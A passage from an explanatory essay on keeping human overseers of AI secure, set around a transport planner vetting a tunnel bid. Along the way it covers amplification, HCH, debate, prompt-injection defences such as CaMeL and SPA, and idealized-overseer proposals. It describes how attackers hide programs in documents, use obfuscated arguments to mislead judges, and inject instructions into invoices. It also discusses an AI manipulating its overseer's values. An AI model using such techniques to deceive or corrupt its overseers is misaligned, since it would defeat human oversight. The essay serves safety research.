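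The planner would have much less responsibility in the third version than in the first. In the first, as an ordinary worker, she would decide for herself what the mayor meant by doing something about the 14. In the third, she would look up how to handle a vague request in a manual, and the system's safety would depend on whether the team had thought of requests like this one.

Working in advance lets the team spend months on a question that the planner has to answer in minutes. Its members can also try to trick her beforehand and add the tricks that work to the manual. Saunders thinks this preparation should be safe because people do it under normal conditions, before any powerful AI is sending them messages. The manual could still leave out the tacit knowledge that Dai worries about, since its writers can't record what they can't put into words.

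Dai asked what advantage human overseers would still have if they only carry out mechanical steps on tiny inputs. They would be "human transistors", and engineers could program the steps directly. Christiano gave two reasons to use amplification anyway. First, someone might write an algorithm that works but is impossibly slow, and repeated amplification and distillation could turn it into something fast enough to compete. Second, people bring more to small inputs than hand-written code does, as in the example of children and the ocean. He considers the first reason more important, but it doesn't require a human overseer.

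Dai also pointed out that the second and third versions leave researchers to solve the important problems in advance, much as low-bandwidth oversight does. Saunders partly agreed. He thought a big table could add some robustness, for example with a thousand different questions that check whether something has gone wrong. But the researchers would still need ways to correct every kind of mistake the system could make.

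### When safe members make an unsafe group

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that the members' good intentions would affect what the group did. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and produces sensible Chinese replies by following rules for manipulating symbols. Searle argued that the room doesn't understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks it can, even though the person inside doesn't, and that the person's taste in food therefore has no effect on what the room orders from a restaurant.

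Yudkowsky called Christiano's scheme a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". If no copy of the planner understands the whole plan, none can tell whether its purpose is good or bad, so the group can plan a fraud even when every copy is honest.

Yudkowsky's test case was a group of agents who each live for one day, start out knowing arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses information about how quickly the slope of the error changes. He chose this technique because he could think of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use it in a design. He suspected that the agents could succeed only by operating a machine they didn't understand, like an immortal dog trained to run a computer. In that case, their goodness would have no influence on how the machine used the technique.

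Christiano agrees that good members don't guarantee a good group, but he thinks a group goes wrong because some process inside it optimizes for the wrong thing. He hopes to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that make them more capable without creating one, and repeat. If the members carry out harmful optimization, he says, "we're back to square one".

They also disagreed about how much thinking people can break into parts. Christiano suggested settling this with experiments on simple tasks, and he thought groups could do things that seemed harder to him than inventing Hessian-free optimization. *Towards formalizing universality* raises the underlying question of whether some reasoning works even though humans fundamentally can't understand it. If such reasoning exists and an unsafe AI uses it, the planner's copies would have to do without it or follow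 it blindly.

The members may not be exact copies of the planner either. Yudkowsky found Christiano's approach exciting partly because a perfect imitation of a good person would be as trustworthy as that person. He thought a model that matched Christiano but was five IQ points less intelligent might still be fine, but one that merely seemed human to other people could have any flaw that people can't detect. Christiano replied that he doesn't count on perfect imitation. A smarter overseer would examine how each new model thinks, and engineers would use separate methods to look for rare catastrophic behaviour.

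### Harmless questions in the wrong order

In Christiano's example, the copies ask what the user wants and then what behaviour is best by those values. In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he said that even a very good model of the user wouldn't make the second question safe. He suggested that the copy instead ask what she should do, given her best guess about the user's values.

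Suppose the first copy reports that the mayor wants children to get to school on time. If another copy takes that as the standard for what is best, she may redesign the whole network around the school day and see the mayor's objections as obstacles. She has a reason to ask him first if she treats the report as a guess, but she also has to remember that it is a guess about *his* values. Otherwise, his answer wouldn't count as evidence of whether the guess was right.

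The difference is easy to miss. Dai had assumed that any sensible copy would allow for uncertainty, and thought Christiano was making some other point. Christiano's description of a person's values would contain a lot of uncertainty anyway. It would cover what the person mostly cares about in certain situations, what might change that, and when they would change their mind, with each part leading to many further messages.

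The copies also have to watch for bad steps while they plan. If one of them is working backwards from a goal and reaches "make sure this person can't stop me", she should recognize that step as bad. Christiano would have the group ask for the fastest way to make toast along with its pros and cons, and work out the two together, rather than ask for the fastest way alone. He thought this was feasible but wasn't sure a group could keep it up through an entire computation.

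### Programs hidden in documents

eric_langlois objected that a group using meta-execution could end up running an attacker's program without any member noticing. Ordinary computing has a similar attack, called return-oriented programming. The attacker takes control of the order in which a program runs fragments of its own legitimate code, and so makes it do something the programmers never intended without needing to add any code. In the same way, an attacker might write a bid for the tram tunnel that exploits the copies' usual habits of looking things up and passing on answers.

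Saunders added that the defence might make such an attack harder to spot. The group may become less secure even though each member becomes more secure. Suppose a bid has 300 numbered clauses, most of which tell the reader to replace one term with another and go to a different clause. A planner who read two pages would wonder why the contractor had written it that way. A copy who sees only clause 112 would find an ordinary cross-reference. The group could have someone check whether the clauses form a suspicious pattern, but someone would have to think of asking.

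Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, was less worried, because HCH is made of people and people can follow an instruction not to run arbitrary programs. Dai replied that overseers with a very narrow view might be unable to do anything complicated without running such programs. Hubinger agreed, but thought this was a reason to expect the system to be weak rather than unsafe. Dai then pointed out that HCH would be safe if everyone in it were told to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Claiming that HCH is safe therefore means little without also specifying how capable it has to be.

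### What the protection costs

Developers will be tempted to abandon a safe system if an unsafe one does the same work better or more cheaply. Christiano therefore wants safety's share of the total cost to shrink towards zero as AI systems become more complex. He would be pessimistic if a safe system always cost ten times as much as an unsafe one, and would consider the approach doomed if the extra cost grew faster than the cost of the unsafe system.

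Splitting a task into pieces can make it harder to learn. Dai noted that machines in 2018 could learn to translate from pairs of sentences but, as far as he knew, couldn't learn enough linguistics to rebuild that ability from its parts. Today's models are much better at explaining grammar, so the example is dated, but the same problem could arise elsewhere. In another example from the discussion, a model might learn to predict a property of a molecule directly from data, whereas an overseer who knows quantum mechanics might break the task into steps of a physical simulation, which are much harder to learn. Christiano replied that the group could also use patterns that work but have no underlying theory, though it would then need some other reason to believe they were safe.

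Mistakes are also harder to correct. When a customer sends back a bad translation, engineers can adjust a neural network with a standard procedure that calculates how much each part contributed to the error. In a tree of copies, one huge branch may have judged how likely the first meaning was while another judged the second, and it isn't clear which copy went wrong. The copies can't check intermediate results against their own feel for the language, as a programmer can, because they no longer have one. Saunders suggested tracing the error back through the tree, one question at a time, while Christiano preferred to record the mistake in a database that later decisions could draw on, but neither had worked out a full method.

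Dai concluded that the approach might be safe if tasks were broken down far enough, or might perform as well as the best AI if they weren't, but that it couldn't do both. Christiano said he was trying to compete only with particular techniques, such as AI that learns by trial and error. He considered learning from a person who might be corrupted a separate problem and not an especially important one, though it is the main problem for someone who wants to protect overseers.

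Hubinger, too, thought that an overseer limited to tiny inputs was unlikely to be competitive. He preferred to let people read whole questions and to deal with strange inputs by filtering the HCH tree. He also expected the human to drop out of the process fairly early, once the model had learned to break questions down and could consult copies of itself.

Filtering would keep more of the planner's tacit knowledge, because she could read the mayor's full request and recognize what he meant. The amount of protection would depend on the filter. If it let through one attack in a hundred, chosen at random, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many attempts, which corresponds to between six and seven bits on Christiano's measure of complexity. If it also blocked one harmless question in a hundred, a tree with ten million questions would lose about 100,000.

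A filter also has to examine an attack to block it, which exposes the filter to the attack. This may not matter much if the filter can only answer "pass" or "block", because a corrupted filter then cannot spread the attack's ideas. But the attacker only needs one input that gets a "pass" and then corrupts the reader. If the filter is another copy of the planner, an argument that persuades her as a reader has probably already persuaded her as a filter.

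## What happened when systems were built from small, isolated pieces?

Since 2018, researchers have tested several parts of the case for splitting up an overseer's work. Some tests measure capability, meaning whether people or models who each see a small part of a task can complete it together. Others measure reliability against chance errors, and only a few measure security against attacks.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

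From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on maths problems in relay. Each had ten minutes, then handed their notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

The players started 40 problems and solved four in a total of 48 hours of work. They spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem, or about seven turns, so some attempts probably ended before a lone programmer would have finished. But more time didn't always help. One problem still had a one-line bug after 41 players had spent almost seven hours on it. Finding the bug required understanding both the problem and the code, which was hard to do in a ten-minute turn.

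One player later described opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. They made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Amplification depends on people being able to create such jobs, and these players had little practice at it. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what trained people could do.

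It tested only capability. Players could read everything their predecessors had left, so a misleading note could have passed from player to player, as the bug did.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought, a research organization that studied how to divide up thinking, gave people much less to read. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review and write a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, even if the claim was false. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

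The analysis covered 2,722 judgements of 49 claims, 24 of which were true. Judges who saw a claim with no argument were guessing. With arguments of about four steps, the group accepted ten of the true claims and one of the false ones. It was therefore right about 69% of the claims, compared with 51% if it had rejected them all.

However, Ought chose the cutoffs for a passing step after seeing the data, and the result depended heavily on them. With different cutoffs, nine of the 25 false claims got through. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and longer arguments were not clearly better than one-step arguments.

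One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from the whole review but hard to show with any short quotation. Similarly, a reviewer could spend two paragraphs showing that a film was innovative without writing a single sentence quotable as evidence. These are the losses Dai predicted for small pieces. An attacker who picks the quotations can also exploit them to mislead a judge without making anything up.

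This trial comes closer to a security test than the relay did, because experts deliberately supported false claims about half the time. But it had no comparison group of judges who read the same arguments whole, so we can't tell whether splitting up the arguments made people harder to mislead.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Debate also breaks large questions down. As in Christiano's game with images, two debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until a judge can settle what remains. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on trials in which people debated physics problems this way. They found fixes for several dishonest tactics. For example, if a debater used an ambiguous phrase, the opponent could question that debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that point. This made it risky to change the phrase's meaning later.

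They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step is at fault. Their simplest example is a very large number that a quick test shows is not prime, although nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime picks a number X, then claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because almost every range a judge might check really does contain no prime factors.

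The same trick works for claims in general. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater can split each of them in a similar way, and the whole set will still contain only one false claim. After ten rounds, one claim in 1,024 is false, and the debater doesn't need to know which.

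Suppose a contractor's AI supports its budget for the tram tunnel with 1,000 cost items. The city's AI has learned from many tunnels that the total is too low, but it can't identify which item is wrong. If a single item causes the shortfall, a planner who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. An honest budget would look much the same to her, because nobody could vouch for all 1,000 items in that one either.

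This is a serious problem for security amplification. Even if each copy of the planner judged her item correctly, the group could still approve a bad budget. The pieces may contain no magic phrase or overwhelming argument, so making them smaller won't remove the attack. Voting won't help either, since the copies aren't making mistakes. Similarly, in iterated amplification, someone could split a question into subquestions the model can't answer. The resulting tree may look as good as a sound one unless someone unpacks all of it.

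Barnes and Christiano thought that people could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They gave no figures for how often the arguments fooled judges and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The trials therefore show a way to attack the procedure, but not how often the attack would succeed.

### Debating without locating the flaw

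In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues changed the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to locate the error. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part whose probability it considers wrong and says whether that probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part, and a human judges the last and smallest question. At each stage, the prover gains only if it was right about the direction of the error.

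For the tunnel, the estimator could give each item a 0.1% chance of being wrong while still reporting that the total is wrong. The prover can't locate the bad item, so it can't reliably pick a probability that is far off and gains almost nothing by continuing. In practice, the prover would have to split the budget over several rounds. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ when the budget is split into q parts, which is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten.

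Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees. On average, an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover with computing effort comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can beat any estimator if it can answer all the subquestions and its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if the probability that its conclusion is wrong is at most ρε whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong.

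In their example, two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Here ρ is 4, so a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion. A budget that is right only if all 1,000 items are right has a ρ of 1,000, so a 0.1% doubt about each item is enough to make the total completely uncertain.

An honest contractor with such a budget could therefore lose. The procedure rejects true conclusions that have no stable argument, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. The contractor could do better with a reserve large enough to cover several wrong items, because a few errors would no longer overturn the total.

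A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the first version's definition of stability. The theorem still assumes that the human answers the final question correctly. The planner benefits from judging one narrow point instead of reading the whole bid, but the guarantee no longer holds if that point can corrupt her. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that honest debaters who follow the rules may still reveal information they shouldn't through the transcript.

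### A million steps without a mistake

Language models are much more accurate when they work in steps, but their errors accumulate. EleutherAI, an AI research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on nested arithmetic expressions. At the simplest level, the model got 66% right when it worked step by step and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels of nesting, these figures fell to 17% and 1.6%.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) added voting at every step. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, leading models working alone usually failed beyond five or six disks.

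MAKER gave each move to a separate agent, which saw the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. It asked for answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, and it discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, a lead of k votes selects the right move with probability

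1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

A model that makes one error in 1,000 answers has almost no chance of getting a million moves right without voting. Requiring a three-vote lead cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion and raises the chance of a perfect run to about 99.9%. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively small model.

This is strong evidence of reliability but weaker evidence of capability, because the researchers supplied the strategy and the agents only had to carry it out.

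It isn't evidence of security, because voting still increases the error rate on any input that fools the model more than half the time. By the same formula, an attack that works on 60% of single answers would work 77% of the time against voting that requires a three-vote lead.

Voting worked in MAKER because the errors were mostly independent. In two preliminary runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong both times. Some errors in the full run were shared, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that discarding long or badly formatted answers reduced shared errors.

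*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes MAKER's voting as random redundancy. The paper's mathematical model of agent networks leaves out general debate, because debating agents can send messages that are persuasive and confidently wrong. Results about groups whose members only make accidental mistakes therefore don't carry over to groups whose members can talk one another into errors.

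MAKER might still help with security in one way, because its agents could pass on little except a move and a position, which left hardly any room for a persuasive message. Twenty disks on three pegs allow 3²⁰ arrangements, or about 3.5 billion, so each agent was close to a low-bandwidth overseer. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that such narrow roles would make agents easier to audit and less able to collude, but they did not test this against an attacker. A planner's work is also much harder to reduce to a list of positions.

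### Keeping untrusted text away from the model in charge

Software engineers have a more immediate reason to isolate parts of an AI system. An assistant that reads a web page or email may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden there, an attack known as prompt injection. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that current language models can't reliably separate instructions from data, and that no widely adopted solution exists.

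One response is to use two models, as the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a privileged model that plans and uses tools but never directly reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but can only return values. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this by having the privileged model write its whole plan as a program.

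Suppose the planner tells her assistant to pay the tunnel contractor's latest invoice. With a design like CaMeL, the request would go through four steps:

1. The privileged model reads her request and writes a program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and gives the invoice to the quarantined model.
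3. The quarantined model returns the amount and the account number. The interpreter records where they came from and who may receive them.
4. Before paying, the interpreter checks the rules for payments. One rule might be that account numbers must come from the city's own register of suppliers.

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the planner's inbox, the attack fails because the privileged model never sees the instruction and the quarantined model can't send anything. But a fraudster could change the account number without adding any instruction. The first three steps would then work normally, and only the rule in the fourth would stop the payment. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) points out that CaMeL's guarantees therefore depend on people writing correct and complete rules for each tool.

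Their own system, SPA, also plans before it reads anything, but it replaces these separate rules with uniform labels. Information from an untrusted source stays untrusted even after the quarantined model has summarized it, and it can't determine an action that requires trusted information. They tested SPA on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in office work, messaging, travel and banking, with 949 attack runs.

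With the isolated planner alone, SPA completed 53% of the tasks when there was no attack, and 0.4% of attacks succeeded. Adding the labels stopped the four attacks that had succeeded but reduced task success to 29%. Most of the loss came from rejected plans, typically because an action depended on something the assistant had read from an outside source, such as the amount on an invoice it had to pay.

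This is evidence about security because the tests included attacks. But every version in the comparison had an isolated planner, so we can't tell from the results how many attacks would have worked without one. Girrens and Wang also used a small model, and a stronger one might complete more tasks.

Other designs try to give up less. *APPA* (2026) lets an assistant open a separate branch to inspect untrusted material and get back only an answer in a fixed format. It completed 64% to 91% of tasks, and no attacks were observed to succeed in 1,320 protected episodes. The rule of three, used in medical trials, puts the upper limit on the attack success rate at about 0.2%, but only for attacks like those tested.

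Another approach is to shorten the messages that pass between the models. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that successful attacks on the strongest models seem to require fairly long messages, and its design takes advantage of this. This is encouraging for low-bandwidth oversight, but the observation is about AI models, and a message too short to hijack a model might still mislead a person.

### How this differs from meta-execution

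CaMeL and meta-execution divide the work differently, but both let an agent use information without reading it. CaMeL's privileged model can pass an account number to a payment tool, much as a copy of the planner in meta-execution can pass on a pointer.

| | Meta-execution | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the untrusted text | Many copies, each with a small piece | A quarantined model, which may read all of it |
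| Who decides the next step | The copies, as replies come in | The privileged model, before anyone reads the text |
| What limits the damage | Small pieces and careful wording | Software that controls the tools |
| What the design protects | The judgement of every copy | The plan and the user's tools |

CaMeL's design allows for the possibility that an attacker completely controls the quarantined model. This is tolerable when the model only has to copy two numbers from an invoice. It matters far more when the task is to decide whether a bid is honest, because the planner then relies on the quarantined model's judgement. If the bid convinces that model, it returns "honest" in the correct format, and the interpreter has no basis for rejecting the answer.

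*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) studied this weakness in assistants that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The privileged model has to plan for everything that might appear on the screen before it has seen any of it. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard set of computer tasks.

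An attacker could not add an action to the plan but could influence which branch the system took. If misleading content on a web page made the quarantined model give a false answer, the system could end up on a malicious site while following its instructions exactly. A single false answer can be enough if an important action depends on it. Foerster and colleagues tried checking answers against the page's underlying code and against a second model, and developed attacks aimed at the weaknesses of each check.

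A summary can also expose the planner herself to an attack. Isolating the privileged model from a bid doesn't protect her if the assistant shows her the bid's most persuasive paragraph. SPA can withhold untrusted text from the display, but she may have asked the assistant to read the bid because she wanted to know what was in it.

Formal proofs can establish exactly what an isolated design prevents. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used a computer proof checker to analyze 25 small example assistants, comparing each with a version that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. An assistant is secure if an attacker can't use an injection to learn anything that they couldn't learn from that version.

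One proof covers assistants that lose access to certain tools as soon as they read untrusted text. It shows that if they permanently lose every tool an injection could use, a single injected action can't leak anything through the messages the attacker sees. If an assistant reads the text first and gives up its tools later, an injection could use them in between.

Two of the examples involve human approval. Suppose the planner approves a reply to the contractor, which lets the assistant send one message. An injection could use that approval to send private data instead, and the system would block the reply she had approved. If her approval covers only the exact words of the reply, the private data can't be sent. An attacker who can measure when messages arrive may still learn whether the data matched the reply, but this is a much smaller leak. The planner makes the same decision in both cases,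 and her protection depends on how precisely the software applies it.

Dongol's proofs cover only leaks, not attacks that make an assistant do something harmful without revealing anything. They also don't apply to groups of assistants.

### Measuring security amplification on people

None of these experiments measured whether splitting up a task makes human overseers harder to attack. Ought's trial had human judges but didn't record how much effort it took to mislead them. The attackers in the software tests targeted AI models.

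Researchers could test this directly by paying people to write bids that ought to fail but that a reader would approve. They would count how many attempts it took to fool one person who read the whole bid, then repeat the test with a group whose members each saw a small piece. If attackers needed 20 attempts against the individual and 400 against the group, splitting the bid would have made an attack 20 times harder to find, a gain of a little over four bits on Christiano's scale.

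The attackers would need to know how the group worked and have time to adapt. Dongol cites a study in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. The attackers should also be free to use obfuscated arguments, which target how the pieces fit together. The group would also have to judge honest bids, since a group that rejected everything could never be fooled.

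## How could an idealized overseer replace the real one?

The other family of safeguards replaces the transport planner's verdict on the whole bid with that of an idealized planner, rather than splitting up the bid to change what she sees. Nobody actually does the idealized planner's thinking, so a designer has to specify who does it in the imagined case, what keeps attacks out, and how an AI could act on a conclusion that nobody has reached.

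### Acting on a verdict nobody has computed

Indirect normativity means defining a goal as whatever a specified process of deliberation would conclude, instead of stating the goal directly. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a simple version. The value U(w) of a possible world w is how good a person would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection. The AI should then take the action a with the highest expected value,

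E[U(w) | do(a)].

The AI only needs to estimate the verdict, which it can do without running the process. Suppose the idealized planner would think about transport for a thousand years. The AI can't simulate that, but it can be almost certain that she would not want the brakes removed from the buses. It may be much less sure about trams, say 60% confident that she would prefer them.

Suppose building the system she would prefer is worth 100 points and building the other is worth nothing. Starting on the trams today has an expected value of 60. If the assistant could spend a year finding out for certain what she would prefer, and the delay would lose 10 points, waiting would be worth 90, so it should wait. But if the year would only raise its confidence to 65%, waiting would be worth 55, and it should start building. Under this formula, the assistant waits only when it expects the gain from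 learning more to exceed the loss from delay.

The real planner's opinions still matter because they are usually the best available evidence of what the idealized planner would think. The assistant can give them less weight when it has reason to distrust them. If the real planner has come to care only about total travel time after a year of slanted conversations, an assistant that answers to the idealized planner can consider that the idealized planner never had those conversations.

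Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a collective version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), with humanity as a whole as the overseer. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. It acts where those wishes agree and holds back where they conflict. For a single person, this mainly means knowing more facts, having considered more arguments and understanding oneself better. In one example, a man believes he wants to outlaw green shoes for the public good, but would drop the idea if he saw how much of it came from bitterness towards people who wear them.

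Yudkowsky's proposal describes what the AI should aim at but not a calculation that would produce the answer.

### A person with an unlimited computer

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define such a goal precisely enough that a computer could produce the answer if it ran for long enough. Applied to the planner, the definition has three parts:

1. A mathematical model of her brain, detailed enough to settle how she would respond to anything.
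2. A simulated environment in which the model has a computer with unlimited power. She can think for as long as she likes, run copies of herself and build better tools for thinking.
3. A number that she eventually outputs, which the AI tries to make as high as possible.

The number can depend on what the AI does because her computer is powerful enough to simulate the real world, including the AI, and she can grade the result.

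The idealized overseer is protected because the simulation receives no messages from outside, so neither a contractor nor the AI can send her anything. This protection is harder to maintain once she wants to grade the AI, because she has to simulate it, and the simulated AI might try to influence her. She would have to decide when she understood enough to look at it safely.

The AI can't run the simulation, but Christiano hoped it could reason about the result as people do. People can read the definition and see roughly what it is for, so an AI that is at least as capable should be able to do the same, and it could learn more by watching or asking real people. A reader objected that an AI might still try to compute an exact answer and use up enormous resources doing so.

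Christiano presented the definition as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI. He later gave two reasons for moving away from it. An AI capable of gaining power might not be able to reason about such an abstract definition, and the hypothetical people in the definition might become very unlike real people and reach different conclusions.

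### HCH as a definition of good judgement

HCH, the imagined tree of people who consult copies of themselves, can also serve as an idealization. In 2016, Christiano called it the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he thought it had many problems.

Nobody in the tree has to think for long. If a question needs ten hours of thought and each copy of the planner works for fifteen minutes, forty copies can work on it in turn, each passing her progress to the next. No copy works long enough to get tired or be worn down by a year of persuasion. But the original question still enters the tree from outside, so a bid that corrupts its reader within fifteen minutes can corrupt the first copy who reads it.

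In the basic version, now often called weak HCH, a copy disappears once she has answered. Suppose the planner asks a copy to study the ground under the proposed tunnel, and the copy replies that digging there is risky. If the planner wants to know why, she has to ask a new copy who has never studied the ground.

In strong HCH, she can go back to the copy who did the study. Copies remain available after they answer, and their messages can contain pointers to other copies. Meta-execution is an attempt to implement this version. Because the copies can store information and retrieve it later, a large enough group can carry out any computation, without the limits that the tree's shape imposes on weak HCH.

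Keeping copies available may leave the planner at the top with little to do. The copy she consults can draw on its own tree of copies and may already be better at the task, so the planner could just keep telling it to continue. Most of the thinking would then happen in one long-lived agent, which would greatly weaken the protection that came from short episodes. Meta-execution keeps earlier versions of each agent, so the planner could at least return to one from before a suspicious conversation.

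To use HCH, engineers have to replace the perfect copies with something they can build. Christiano defines HCHᴾ, for a prediction algorithm P, as P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Engineers can train P to make this prediction much as they train the model in iterated amplification. Christiano distinguishes HCHᴾ from P's prediction of HCH itself, an infinite tree that nobody has observed. He expects HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general but to be easier to build.

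### Handing over one day at a time

The third construction comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an Alignment Research Center (ARC) report mainly about how to get an AI to disclose the information it has. In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond by searching for actions after which a camera will still show the diamond. Some of those actions involve tampering with the camera. The AI must somehow represent the tampering to predict the camera image, and the aim is to get it to answer truthfully when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

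Even if this works for plain factual questions, the planner couldn't ask the AI how good the world will be in three hundred years, because that may depend on ideas nobody has had yet. Christiano and colleagues therefore have her answer the easier question of whom she would trust to decide next.

The AI considers many possible futures, each containing a version of the overseer from tomorrow. In one she has eaten and slept, and in another she missed dinner because the AI locked a door. She asks the AI factual questions about what happened to each version and picks the one she trusts most, called H₁. The AI then predicts whom H₁ would pick, which gives H₂, and so on. Each delegate can be a slightly later self, someone wiser, or even a machine. After many steps the chain reaches H_limit, who has had time to develop the necessary ideas. The AI chooses the action it predicts H_limit would like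 best.

The AI needs to know very little about what H_limit, a person in the distant future, will want. Whatever she wants, she will probably be unhappy if the AI let people come to harm or lose control of their resources. The AI can therefore keep people safe, gather resources that would be useful for many purposes, and wait for instructions. Any AI that seeks power has to make similar predictions about how resources will be used later, and Christiano and colleagues expect that an equally capable AI working for people could make them too.

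The people in this chain live in the real world under the AI's protection, unlike the simulated planner in the 2012 definition. This works only if it is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI gathers influence. People must also accept a future in which AI mostly waits for them to work out what is good, and both they and the AI must reason sensibly about the arrangement.

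Small mistakes can add up. In an invented example, if each daily handover had a 0.1% chance of going to someone whose values had been corrupted, and nobody ever recovered, the chance of corruption would be about 31% after a year and 97% after ten. Christiano and colleagues accept this kind of risk, pointing out that people already live with it, since everyone's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. The chain of handovers is meant to let people proceed slowly and carefully without being overtaken by others who don't, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

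A reply in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* takes the same view. It says ARC's work doesn't replace people deciding how they want to reflect and develop. If AI takes part in that process, people should decide when and how, and competition shouldn't force the choice on them.

Dai questioned whether the AI could predict the delegates well enough. After many choices, the chain might arrive at a person in a very unlikely future, and an AI that only needs to understand likely futures may have no reason to be good at predicting her. Christiano replied that he imagines delegates who are almost indistinguishable from people who will actually exist. He also saw a risk that a later delegate would realize the AI had made a bad choice years before but keep quiet, because if the AI took her advice, it would bring about a different future without her in it.

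### Manipulation that nobody can recognize

The planner can tell whether tomorrow's version of her has eaten, but she may not be able to tell whether someone has changed that version's values, and the AI's factual answers may not help. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years after watching it, a person decides to devote their life to making paperclips and finds nothing wrong when they look back over their reasoning.

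The proposed defence relies on such an outcome being rare. Suppose the person might have seen any of a thousand advertisements and, before watching, had no strong preference among them. In 999 of the resulting futures, the later self rates a world full of paperclips at 5 out of 100. In the future with the marketer's advertisement, the rating is 95. The average is 5.09, so the AI should not conclude that the person wants paperclips. Neither the person nor the AI has to identify the manipulation or understand how it worked.

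This is one of the few proposals aimed directly at value corruption, but it is only a sketch. The AI has to answer questions about what would have happened if an attacker had acted differently, and Christiano and colleagues don't know whether it could. If the marketer's AI is much more capable than the one defending the person, the defending AI may be unable to work out which futures the marketer was choosing between.

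The average can also be wrong. Imagine that people reason well only in ordinary air and that almost any other mixture of gases would slowly drive them mad, with no obvious symptoms at first. An AI that averaged over all possible atmospheres would conclude that madness was the normal result of human thought and that sanity was a strange exception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the AI favour conditions like the ones people are adapted to, but not whatever happens by default, because that may already include someone else's manipulation.

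The assistant itself may have a reason to manipulate, since making the planner's future self delighted with a poor transit system may be much easier than building a good one. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a general form of this problem. An agent that is still learning its values already acts on its current values, which can give it a motive to interfere with the learning. Armstrong proposes an "indifferent" agent, which has no such motive.

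Christiano and colleagues suggest separating the person who evaluates a future from the people who live in it. If the planner's later self in one future judges a different future, making the second future's residents easy to please doesn't improve that future's score. They describe this as a special case of decoupled reinforcement learning, an idea from earlier work by Tom Everitt.

### When judgements from a safe place are enough

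In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied an AI that learns from rewards that may be wrong. In a situation s, the AI should receive the true reward R(s), but it receives Cₛ(R(s)), where Cₛ is the situation's effect on the reward. For an overseer, R(s) could be what the planner would say with her judgement intact, and Cₛ could be a persuasive assistant's effect on what she says.

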